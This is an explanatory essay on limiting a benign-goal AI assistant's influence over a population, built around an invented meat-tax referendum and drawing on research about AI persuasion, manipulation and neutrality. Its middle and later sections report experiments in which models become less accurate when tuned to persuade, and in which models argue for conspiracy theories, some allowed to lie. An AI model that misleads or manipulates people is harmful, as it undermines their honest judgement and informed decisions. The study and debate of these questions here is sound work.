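# When should an AI's influence over a population be limited, even if its goals are benign?

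## What is being asked, and a case to test the answers

People consult AI assistants, programs that converse in ordinary language, about work, health, money and politics, and the answers change some of what those people believe, want and do. Public debate about this influence has mostly concerned bad actors, such as fraudsters, propagandists and governments with fake accounts. A different problem arises when nobody means harm. The operator of an assistant may have a benign goal, meaning one that it says, and may sincerely believe, is good for the people influenced or for others. If much of a population uses the assistant, that population's opinions may drift towards the operator's goal. The question is whether anyone should then limit the influence, and why. A limit can be any restraint on an assistant's methods, topics, reach, speed or ownership, and it can come from the system itself, its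 developer, its users or the law.

An invented case helps test the answers. All 40 million voters in a country consult the same AI assistant each week, about tax forms, sore knees and what to cook. The company that operates it says openly that it wants people to be healthier and animals to suffer less. The assistant never lies, but its answers about food favour eating less meat. Someone who wants a quick supper for four sees lentil stew listed above beef stew, and someone who asks about cholesterol reads about processed meat early in the answer. The country will soon hold a referendum on a meat tax, and the two sides are level in the polls.

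Is anything wrong here, and if so, what? A vegetarian aunt who cooked lentils for her guests and talked about processed meat would do much the same as the assistant, and nobody would propose to regulate her. So either the assistant is as innocent as the aunt, or something about its position makes the difference. Now suppose an equally sincere company cared most about the survival of cattle-farming villages, and its assistant listed the beef first. Someone who objects to this assistant but not to the one that favors lentils is objecting to the content of the advice, while someone who objects to both is objecting to the arrangement and needs to explain what is wrong with it.

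### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any change an AI system makes in what people believe, want or do, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion is influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by deceit, pressure or concealment.

Not all researchers use the words this way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Its category of rational persuasion, which relies on transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, is close to persuasion in the narrower sense. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously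 evaluates, from manipulation, which often works covertly and exploits weaknesses in how people judge. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses "AI persuasion" for any case in which a system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, manipulation involves deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. If nobody intended the lean towards lentils, it is hard to see how it could count as manipulation under that definition, however it affects people. It might count under a definition based only on whether the influence bypasses the user's judgement, and philosophers disagree about where to draw the line.

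Much of what the assistant does seems to be neither persuasion nor manipulation. When it answers the question about cholesterol, it gives reasons that the user can check. When it lists one recipe above another, it gives no reasons, but it doesn't deceive or pressure anyone, and the beef stew is only one line further down. Supermarkets do something similar when they put apples at eye level. Even if the assistant isn't manipulating anyone, we still have to decide what to make of such mild influence when it is repeated every week across a whole electorate.

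### How far, how many, and in which direction

When people call an assistant influential, they may mean any of three quantities. Effect per person is how much the assistant influences each person. Reach is how many people it influences. Correlation is how far the effects on different people point the same way because those people all consult the same or similar systems.

An influence can have a strong effect on each person, reach many people, or push them all in the same direction without doing all three. A mother may have an enormous effect on one child. A horoscope column may nudge a million readers, but in different directions depending on their star signs. An advertising jingle barely affects each listener, but it reaches a large radio audience and pushes them all towards the same soap.

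A little notation keeps the quantities separate. Suppose the assistant shifts each person's attitude to the meat tax by some amount *d* on a scale, positive for a shift towards the tax and negative for a shift away from it. Reach, *N*, is the number of people whose *d* is not zero. Effect per person, *m*, is the average size of the shift, ignoring its sign. For correlation, a simple measure *c* takes the sum of all the shifts with their signs, drops the sign of the total, and divides by the sum of their sizes. (This is not the statistician's correlation coefficient, only a measure of agreement in direction.) It equals 1 when everyone moves the same way and 0 when the movements cancel out. The net push on the population is then

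*N* × *m* × *c*.

If four people each move two points towards the tax, the net push is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. If two of them move towards it and two move away, each by two points, reach and effect per person are unchanged but the net push is zero.

This helps explain why people who argue about AI influence so often talk past each other. A psychologist who finds that a single conversation changes little is describing *m*. Someone who fears for the referendum may accept that finding and still worry, because *N* is 40 million and *c* may be close to 1. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, suggest that the primary risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content more than in the persuasiveness of any one message. Their examples are mostly deliberate influence campaigns, but the point also applies to an assistant whose operator means well.

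### Legitimacy, consent and pluralism

Legitimacy is what makes it acceptable for someone to hold power over others. If a spectator at a football match walks onto the pitch and starts awarding free kicks, the players will object even if his decisions are correct. Power can therefore lack legitimacy even when its holder uses it well, and a referee can keep his legitimacy despite refereeing a match badly. Nobody appointed the company in the case to improve the nation's diet, but nobody appoints newspaper columnists either, and most people think a columnist needs no mandate to argue for a change in diet. Whether the company needs one depends on whether its position gives it power over voters or only lets it take part in their debate.

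Consent is permission given knowingly and freely, by someone who could refuse or withdraw it. A patient who signs the form for a knee operation has not agreed to let the surgeon take out her appendix as well, even if she would be better off without it. The users in the case agreed to something when they opened the assistant, and a careful user could know the company's aims, since it has published them. But most users only wanted help with supper, and some would find it hard to leave because the same assistant does their tax forms. The case also raises a problem that the operation doesn't, because a user can consent to changes in their own opinions but not to a meat tax that falls on everybody, including people who would have refused.

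Pluralism is the lasting presence of different reasonable views and ways of living in a society, and also the case for protecting that variety. Suppose four neighbours share a meal once a month. One keeps halal, one hunts, one gave up meat at twelve, and one has never thought about it. They argue, and sometimes one of them picks up a new recipe or begins to doubt their own view. If all four started cooking from the same book, each might eat better, but the group would lose some of its variety, and with it the person most likely to notice a mistake in the book. Variety is not always worth keeping. Few people regret that doctors no longer disagree about whether smoking is harmful. The difficulty is telling whether people agree because the evidence was good or because they all asked the same adviser.

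### What sets an AI system apart

Preachers, newspapers and health ministries have long tried to change what large numbers of people think, often with benign goals. A ministry that puts up posters about red meat sends a single message to many people, and Hinds and colleagues count public health messages among the ordinary ways persuasion guides what people do. An AI assistant differs from all of these in at least four ways, each a matter of degree.

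The assistant has the same dispositions, or settled tendencies to answer in one way rather than another, in every conversation. A model gets its dispositions from training and from its operator's instructions, so the company can change what 40 million people read by changing one system. A bishop who wanted every pulpit to preach against beef would have to persuade the priests, and those who keep cattle might refuse. A hundred cookery writers with 400,000 readers each would match the assistant's reach, but even if they all favoured lentils, each would have come to that view separately and could give it up separately. Burtell and Woodside warn that if machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, human beliefs might become highly correlated with those of the machines, and might depend on the very small group of people who run them.

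The conversations are also private. Rival editors can read a newspaper and attack its slant, but a voter sees only her own exchanges with the assistant, and a lean that affects one supper in ten will look like chance to her. Outsiders can put test questions to the assistant and count how often it suggests lentils, which gives some protection, but they do not normally see what it tells a person who has confided in it for two years.

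People also listen differently in private. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generative AI systems prompt users to experience their output as if it came from an agent with intentions, even when those users do not believe the system is conscious. Burtell and Woodside give the example of advertising boasts such as "this is the best product ever", which the US Federal Trade Commission does not evaluate, presumably because customers recognize them as boasts. The same customers might take those words much more seriously from a personal assistant they trust.

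A third difference is that a single user has very little power to change what the assistant tells everyone else. A parishioner with a good argument can talk to the preacher after church and may change next Sunday's sermon for the whole congregation. A user may get an assistant to concede a point within minutes, but the concession normally ends with the conversation, or at most stays with that user's account, and the next person who asks about supper is still offered lentils first. Developers do train new models on what users say and prefer, so users have some influence as a group. An assistant can also raise a subject more often than a person can. Burtell and Woodside compare it with a doctor who wants a patient to exercise more. Months may pass between appointments, whereas a machine can return to the subject as often as works best. Some systems now act without a prompt, including OpenAI's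 always-on personal agents, called dots, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

Finally, influence can occur without anyone intending it. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to investigate whether LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. While talking with the model he became convinced that it was sentient, and he later said so in public. As Burtell and Woodside point out, Google had not wanted to convince him of this. In the invented case, the company may have written the lean towards lentils into the assistant's instructions. The lean could just as well have come from the text the model learned from, or from the tastes of the people who rated its answers, and the company may have noticed it afterwards and been pleased. We can ask what a preacher or a ministry was trying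 to achieve, but there may be no answer to that question for a given habit of an assistant.

None of this makes an assistant a strong persuader in any single conversation. Burtell and Woodside give several reasons to doubt that it would be, including that people often distrust new technology and that a machine has no body and so no first-hand experience. They remark that a restaurant review is worth more from someone who can taste the food, and the same applies to an assistant's recommendation of lentils.

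### How many people use these systems

The invented country goes beyond anything that exists, but by less than it would have a few years ago. CTV News reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. By the company's press briefing of 2 December, the figure was more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat, or roughly one person in seven worldwide. Google's Gemini app has also passed one billion users, but *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives that as a monthly count, which includes people who open the app only once, so it is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure.

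Use is also uneven. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Those shares cover all AI systems, while the case supposes a single assistant. The market also partly resembles the case in this respect, since OpenAI claimed earlier in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. All these totals measure reach at most. The companies count a person who wants a spreadsheet formula and a person who wants to know how to vote as one user each, regardless of how much the AI influenced either of them.

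### Four answers

People can reasonably disagree about the lentils and the referendum. Some think honest persuasion needs no limit. If the assistant tells the truth and gives reasons that people can reject, persuading 40 million of them is no more objectionable than persuading one. Others go further and welcome the influence, because it improves health and reduces suffering, and limiting it would give up some of those benefits. A third group objects that the company holds power over a nation's opinions and answers to nobody for it, and that using this power well does not make it legitimate. A fourth group worries less about who holds the power than about everyone moving the same way at once, which leaves fewer people in a position to notice when the shared adviser is wrong.

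## First view: honest persuasion needs no ceiling

On the means-only view, influence is wrong only when its methods are wrong. If the assistant lies to a user about cholesterol, it wrongs her even if she is its only user. Someone who holds this view can favour strict rules against deceit but rejects a ceiling, meaning a limit on how many people honest persuasion may reach or how far it may move them.

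### Why numbers should not matter

Suppose a regulator imposed a ceiling, so that the assistant had to stop mentioning processed meat once a million users had read about it. The next user has the same cholesterol problem as earlier users and asks the same question, but she gets a worse answer. The regulator has kept a true and useful fact from her because of what other people already know. A looser limit, such as a weekly quota of remarks about meat, would still keep someone from hearing a reason she would have wanted to hear.

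A natural objection to the means-only view is that harmless acts can add up. A thousand people cutting across a lawn will wear a path, even though one person would do no damage. A defender of the view can answer that feet wear down grass automatically, whereas an honest argument moves 40 million people only if each of them judges it to be a good one.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic source for this concern with the listener. Mill argued that silencing an opinion robs the people who disagree with it even more than the people who hold it. They lose the chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is right, and the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from arguing against it if it is wrong. His best-known exception depends on the danger of immediate violence, not the size of the audience. The law may punish someone who tells an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that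 corn dealers starve the poor, but a newspaper may print the same opinion for many more people.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended free speech from the listener's position in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that a government cannot justify restricting speech on the grounds that listeners may come to believe something false, or may do harm because the speech convinced them it was worth doing. He thought people who see themselves as autonomous could not let the state decide which reasons they get to weigh. If the assistant's answers convince voters to pass the meat tax, cattle farmers lose money, but under Scanlon's principle that loss does not justify keeping the answers from voters. He later judged the principle too broad, and it is hard to reconcile with ordinary rules against misleading advertisements.

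Listeners' interests can also support some limits. Alexander Meiklejohn, who defended free speech in 1948 as a condition of self-government, took the town meeting as his model. He wanted everything worth saying to be said, even if not everybody got to speak. If one of twenty like-minded townspeople has already made their shared argument, the chairman can stop the other nineteen from repeating it. The assistant likewise gives much the same argument 40 million times. But a town meeting lasts one evening and hears one speaker at a time, so each repetition uses up somebody else's turn, whereas a voter who asks the assistant about cholesterol takes no time away from the farmers' union. That reply works as long as the farmers' union can be heard elsewhere.

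### Where manipulation begins

If only the means matter, a great deal depends on which means count as manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, draws the line at deceit, which manipulation uses in place of reasons. He does not claim that honest persuasion needs no ceiling, which would require the further premise that only the means can make influence wrong. By his distinction, the assistant would not be manipulating anyone, since it never lies. But listing the lentils first, like deceit, gives nobody a reason to choose them, and several philosophers have accounts of manipulation that cover more than deceit.

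Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The company in the case publishes its aims, but a user choosing supper is probably not thinking about them, and a habit of choosing from the top of the list could count as a weakness. If the company wrote the lean into the assistant's instructions to exploit that habit, it is probably manipulation under this definition, though it is debatable whether an announced policy is covert. An unintended lean would not count, even if it had the same effect on what the user eats.

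On Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to put another person into a mental state that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards, such as a false belief or an exaggerated fear. Nothing needs to be hidden. The company thinks most people give too little thought to animals, so by its standards a user who starts thinking about them is in a better state, and the company is not manipulating her. The same is true of the equally sincere company that worries about cattle villages. But if the first company's own dieticians believe that one sausage a week does hardly any harm, and the assistant words its answers to make users afraid of that sausage, this is manipulation on Noggle's account, even if every sentence is true and the users live longer. A fanatic who frightens people about sausages is not manipulating them, on the same account, if he is just as frightened himself.

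Michael Klenk also rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. On his view, an aunt who sighs in front of the whole table that she will just throw the lentils away is manipulating her guests openly. For Klenk, the mark of a manipulator is indifference to whether his method of influencing someone shows that person good reasons. Suppose the company tries two recipe orders, finds that one gets more people to cook lentils, and keeps it for that reason alone. On Klenk's account, this is manipulation. If the company lists lentils first because the user asked for something cheap and quick, it isn't. The user sees the same screen in both cases, so nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the company is manipulating the user.

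Klenk's test fits the means-only view in one respect: it concerns only how the influence works. But companies routinely keep whatever wording or layout gets results. If doing so counts as manipulation, the claim that honest persuasion needs no ceiling applies to much less of what a large assistant does than it first seemed to.

### Sorting influence by how it works

Developers need a test they can apply without settling this dispute. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, sort influence by psychological mechanism in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to weaken that person's decision-making. The definition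 doesn't require intent, so a slant that came from the training text could qualify.

El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of influence from harm done by its outcome. If an assistant gives a man sound reasons to eat more healthily and he then develops an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful, but nothing was wrong with the process. Manipulation always does some harm in the process, because it interferes with a person's ability to decide, whether or not the outcome is bad. They focus on process partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Counting calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They mean safeguards on process to work alongside the existing rules on outcomes, whereas a strict means-only view would leave the outcomes of honest persuasion to the people who make the choices.

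El-Sayed and colleagues rank six mechanisms by how likely they are to harm a person's decision-making, though they admit the ranking is inexact. Deception ranks highest, together with a group of tactics that includes threats, fearmongering and gaslighting. Building trust, seeming human and arranging the choices a person sees rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting honest reasons to someone's concerns is part of arguing well. A traveller in a hurry wants to know that the train is fast, while another may care more about its emissions. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, for instance by directing a frightening message at an anxious user.

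Most of what the assistant does with supper is arranging choices. No arrangement is neutral, because some recipe has to come first. It becomes manipulative when it exploits a bias to hide or distract from the most relevant information. The categories also mix in practice, and a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. Still, a developer can have testers try to get the assistant to fearmonger, or train a classifier to flag fearmongering, without first deciding how many people the assistant may influence. Laws can likewise ban particular manipulative techniques without setting such a limit.

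### When persuasion and accuracy pull apart

On the means-only view, a more persuasive assistant is no worse than a less persuasive one as long as both are honest. But making an assistant more persuasive may make it less honest, even if nobody wants that. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation.

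The researchers varied the model, its training, its information about the participant and its strategy. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Some models got extra training to imitate dialogues that had changed people's minds. For others, a second model, called a reward model, chose from at least 12 possible replies the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. The eight strategies included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and presenting many facts.

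Facts worked best. Models that had instructions to use them moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation added less than half a point. An AI fact-checker with web search then rated 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated most of the claims accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

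| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies of open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models imitate persuasive dialogues | no significant change | +4.9 |
| Model told to use invented facts | no significant change | −2.5 |

Telling a model to use facts could itself reduce its accuracy. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The model would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and the share rated inaccurate would rise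 from 16% to 30%, which means about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

Part of this is compatible with the means-only view. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. The imitation training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among open models given the same ordinary conversational training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. A developer might therefore be able to check for accuracy without making a model much less persuasive. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, finds it unsurprising that strong arguments persuade people, though he adds that some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate.

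But even if the company in the case is sincere, tuning its assistant to win over as many people as possible may make the assistant less accurate, without anyone having chosen to mislead. The reward model in the experiments picked replies only by how far they were likely to change opinion, which looks very much like the indifference that Klenk describes, even when the reply it picked was true. The side an assistant argues for may also matter, so two equally sincere companies could use the same methods and mislead their users to different degrees. In related experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, reported in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, probably, according to the researcher David Rand, because their training data contained more inaccurate right-leaning material.

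The number of claims causes a problem even when all of them are true. Someone who gets 22 claims in nine minutes has less than 25 seconds to read and consider each one. She is free to reject any of them, but she can't inspect them all. A defender of honest persuasion should probably count that against the assistant, since the freedom to inspect reasons was what made persuasion acceptable.

### True statements that lean one way

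Even a perfectly accurate assistant could choose which facts to mention. Suppose there are twenty true and equally weighty points about the meat tax, ten on each side, and each point doubles a voter's odds that its side is right. A voter who starts undecided and hears all twenty stays undecided. If she hears only five points for the tax and one against, she ends up at 16 to 1 in favour. She could allow for this if she knew how the assistant had chosen the points, but she is likely to treat them as a fair sample.

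The newsletter essay *Believe Me* gives a less clear-cut example. Someone can tell an entirely true story about immigration from the point of view of overstretched city services, and another from the point of view of refugees fleeing oppression. Both matter, and a system that answers a short question has to put one of them first. El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme includes such cherry-picking among the ways of arranging a person's choices, but it doesn't show developers which selection would be fair. Leaving things out isn't unfair in itself, since someone who asks what to make for supper doesn't want thousands of recipes.

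Mill knew the problem from human debate. He counted suppressing facts and arguments among the worst offences a debater can commit, but he thought the law should leave it alone because people do it all the time in perfectly good faith. The company in the case could well be acting in good faith too. Mill relied on other people to supply what the speaker had left out.

### When rebuttal works

The means-only view depends heavily on this remedy. If the assistant talks about processed meat, the farmers' union can talk about jobs, and the assistant built to protect cattle villages can list the beef first. Voters hear both sides and decide. Nobody has to judge which facts deserve more space or stop the first assistant from telling people something true.

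For this to work, critics have to know what they are answering, but the assistant's conversations are private. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that we often rely on the press and public outcry to expose bad political advertising campaigns. Outsiders can put test questions to the assistant, but that only partly makes up for the privacy, and the farmers' union would do better if the company also had to publish the assistant's instructions. This openness fits the means-only view well, since it helps listeners judge what they hear without taking anything away from them.

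A general warning about bias seems a poor substitute for a rebuttal. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their political party. The warning weakened the model's effect on their views by 28%, so most of the effect remained. Because the model was correcting mistakes, the warning also left people more wrong than they would otherwise have been. Such a warning doesn't tell people what the model left out. A full rebuttal might do much better, but the experiment did not test one.

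The voter also has to hear the rebuttal from a source other than the one it is meant to correct. This is hard in the invented country. A voter hears a cattle farmer say on the radio that the tax will close his village school, and she asks the assistant whether he is right. It answers truthfully that the school has been losing pupils for years, and mentions further down that the village would lose jobs because of the tax.

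## Second view: influence for good ends should be welcomed

Limiting an assistant's influence can also limit the good it does. Suppose the lean towards lentils prevents one early death a year for every 100,000 users. Among 40 million users, that is 400 lives a year. A rule that made the assistant stop leaning would lose that benefit in order to protect people from being influenced by the order of a list of recipes. On the second view, the company should continue this benevolent steering, which means aiming influence at an end because the end is good.

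Supporters of this view argue that an assistant influences people whatever its developer does, so a developer who refuses to choose the direction of that influence leaves it to chance. They conclude that if the influence is unavoidable, it should do some good.

### No neutral place on the counter

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known version of the first step in *Nudge* (2008). They imagine the head of a school cafeteria who finds that moving the dishes around changes what children eat. She can arrange the food for health, for profit or at random, but she has to put it somewhere. They call someone in her position a choice architect, and they define a nudge as any feature of the arrangement that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or making it much more expensive. Moving the salad to the front is a nudge, but taking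 chips off the menu isn't.

Defaults can have a large effect on what people do. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Under the old rule, fewer than half of comparable employees had joined. Under the new one, 86% were in the plan. The old rule was also a nudge, toward not saving. But a well-intentioned default can still leave some people worse off. Many of the new members stayed with the plan's low default contribution and cautious fund, which few employees had picked when they had to choose for themselves.

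Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI systems cannot avoid taking sides in politics. Even an assistant that recommended a moderate policy, such as a small meat tax, would be taking a position rather than staying neutral between a large tax and none. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality from its consequences, which are too uncertain, or from intentions, which outsiders can't fully see. Models also pick up political leanings from their training, and a model that was neutral on average could still favor one side in a particular answer.

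These reasons aren't equally strong. The two sides in the hypothetical referendum are level in the polls, so it is hard to say which side silence would help. But the point about training seems right, and it also applies to the recipe example. If the company stopped favoring certain recipes and sorted them by popularity instead, beef might come first because people cooked a lot of it last year.

### Getting close to neutral

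Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should stop trying. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways of approximating it. Here is what each might mean for a voter who asks about the meat tax:

| Approach | What the voter gets | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | She may miss information she needs |
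| Avoidance | Related facts, such as the current tax on food | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable position on the tax | Somebody must decide which positions are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label that says so | The slant may influence her anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other voter | It ignores her circumstances, and everyone may get the same slant |
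| Reflective neutrality | An answer that mirrors her own politics | It may harden the views she already has |
| System transparency | Published information on how the assistant leans overall | People who know of a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse her |

Some of these conflict. If an AI gives everyone the same answer, any slant in it pushes the whole electorate one way, whereas reflective neutrality would push an evenly divided electorate in both directions. The net push could then be close to zero, even if every voter became more stubborn.

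Too much balance can also be a fault. When Fisher and colleagues tested models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was better. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21%. These figures are rough because GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human checks of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

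### From harmless to helpful

*Positive Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, makes the case for the second step. It argues that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, has concentrated on preventing harm. The paper compares this with twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about mental illness but could not work out from illness alone what a good life is. An assistant that suggested fried sausages every night and praised the user's taste might not break any safety rule. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to aim for what they call flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships.

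*Positive Alignment* opposes letting developers decide what flourishing is for everyone. It warns that its own programme could become paternalism if a system hid its values, pushed users towards a narrow set of them, and passed this off as kindness. It distinguishes what it calls consented guidance, where a user authorises a system to help her act on her own longer-term goals, from technocratic imposition, where somebody else sets the goals. If a user has asked for help with eating less meat, putting the lentils first is consented guidance. A user who only asked for a quick supper has authorised much less, so *Positive Alignment* gives the company weaker support than its title suggests.

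*AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues for "proactive prosocial drives", meaning tendencies to benefit people other than the user, even when this makes the AI slightly less helpful to the user. The main reason is that the combined benefits could be enormous. Forethought does not propose systems that pursue their own idea of the good in everything they do. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who works with Forethought, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he prefers prosocial drives to training an AI to promote a particular moral view.

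It matters how an assistant acts on such a drive. *AI for decision advice*, a research note from Forethought, recommends that an AI openly raise an important ethical consideration that someone has missed, without applying pressure. The assistant in the case could mention once that animal welfare is an issue in the referendum, then drop the subject. That would be easier to defend than quietly moving the lentils up the list, because the user could respond. It might also annoy users who only wanted help with supper, and some of them would switch to another assistant if one were available.

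### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can improve what people believe comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds and responded to that evidence. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

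*Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian version of a magazine article by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, gives the example of people who think the attacks of 11 September 2001 were staged. They often say that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees that it doesn't, but adds that the fuel burns hot enough to weaken steel by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower.

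The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average and reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. Someone who starts at 80 and falls by 20% ends at 64, so a typical participant had more doubts but still leaned towards the theory. About a quarter stopped believing it. The effect was still there two months later in the first of the two experiments, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

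In 2026, *Science*, the journal that published the study, issued an expression of concern to warn readers of possible problems with it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* mentions inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows that a coding error had added to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

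Other experiments had similar results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the conversation, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in a control group. A single reply tailored to the person also had a large effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that a conversation also improved attitudes towards Jews among participants who started out unfavourable.

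Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, are more cautious. They analysed transcripts from the 2024 study and found a good deal of resistance among the people most invested in their theories. One participant told the chatbot that it treated anything in writing as true. Wardle and colleagues also doubt that surveys before and after a conversation capture lasting changes, such as where people look for information. The two-month follow-up partly addresses this objection, though it still relied on what people said they believed.

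### Talking people into them

The method also works in reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for the theory or against it. It had permission to lie, except in one experiment where its instructions were to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief changed as follows, in points out of 100:

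| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth system, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The participants were undecided, whereas those in the 2024 study were believers, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But most of the theories were false, and most of the models could promote them about as well as refute them. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, people even thought the AI promoting the theory had better arguments than the one refuting it.

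Truth did have some advantages. In the same experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. After researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims, their belief fell below where it had started. Outside an experiment, somebody would first have to notice that the AI was misleading people.

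The instruction to be truthful was the most useful safeguard. It removed about two-thirds of the AI's power to promote a conspiracy theory and hardly affected its power to refute one. The AI's remaining power to promote such a theory came largely from true statements that it selected or arranged to suggest a false conclusion.

The two sets of experiments show that an AI's success in changing minds is poor evidence that it is right. If the assistant gets millions of people to cook lentils, that doesn't show that lentils are the better supper. Defenders of steering can accept this, since they never claimed that persuasion always leads to truth. They can say that it matters a great deal which way people are steered and that a responsible company should choose the direction carefully, but then they have to explain why the company should be the one to choose.

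### Why influencing isn't the same as aiming

The fact that an assistant will always have some influence doesn't show that its operator may aim that influence wherever it thinks best. A teacher who can't completely ignore neat handwriting when she marks essays still shouldn't give extra marks to the children whose politics she likes. Instead of choosing which recipes to favour, the company could shuffle the suitable ones. Each user would still be more likely to cook whatever came first, but the effects would roughly cancel out across the country.

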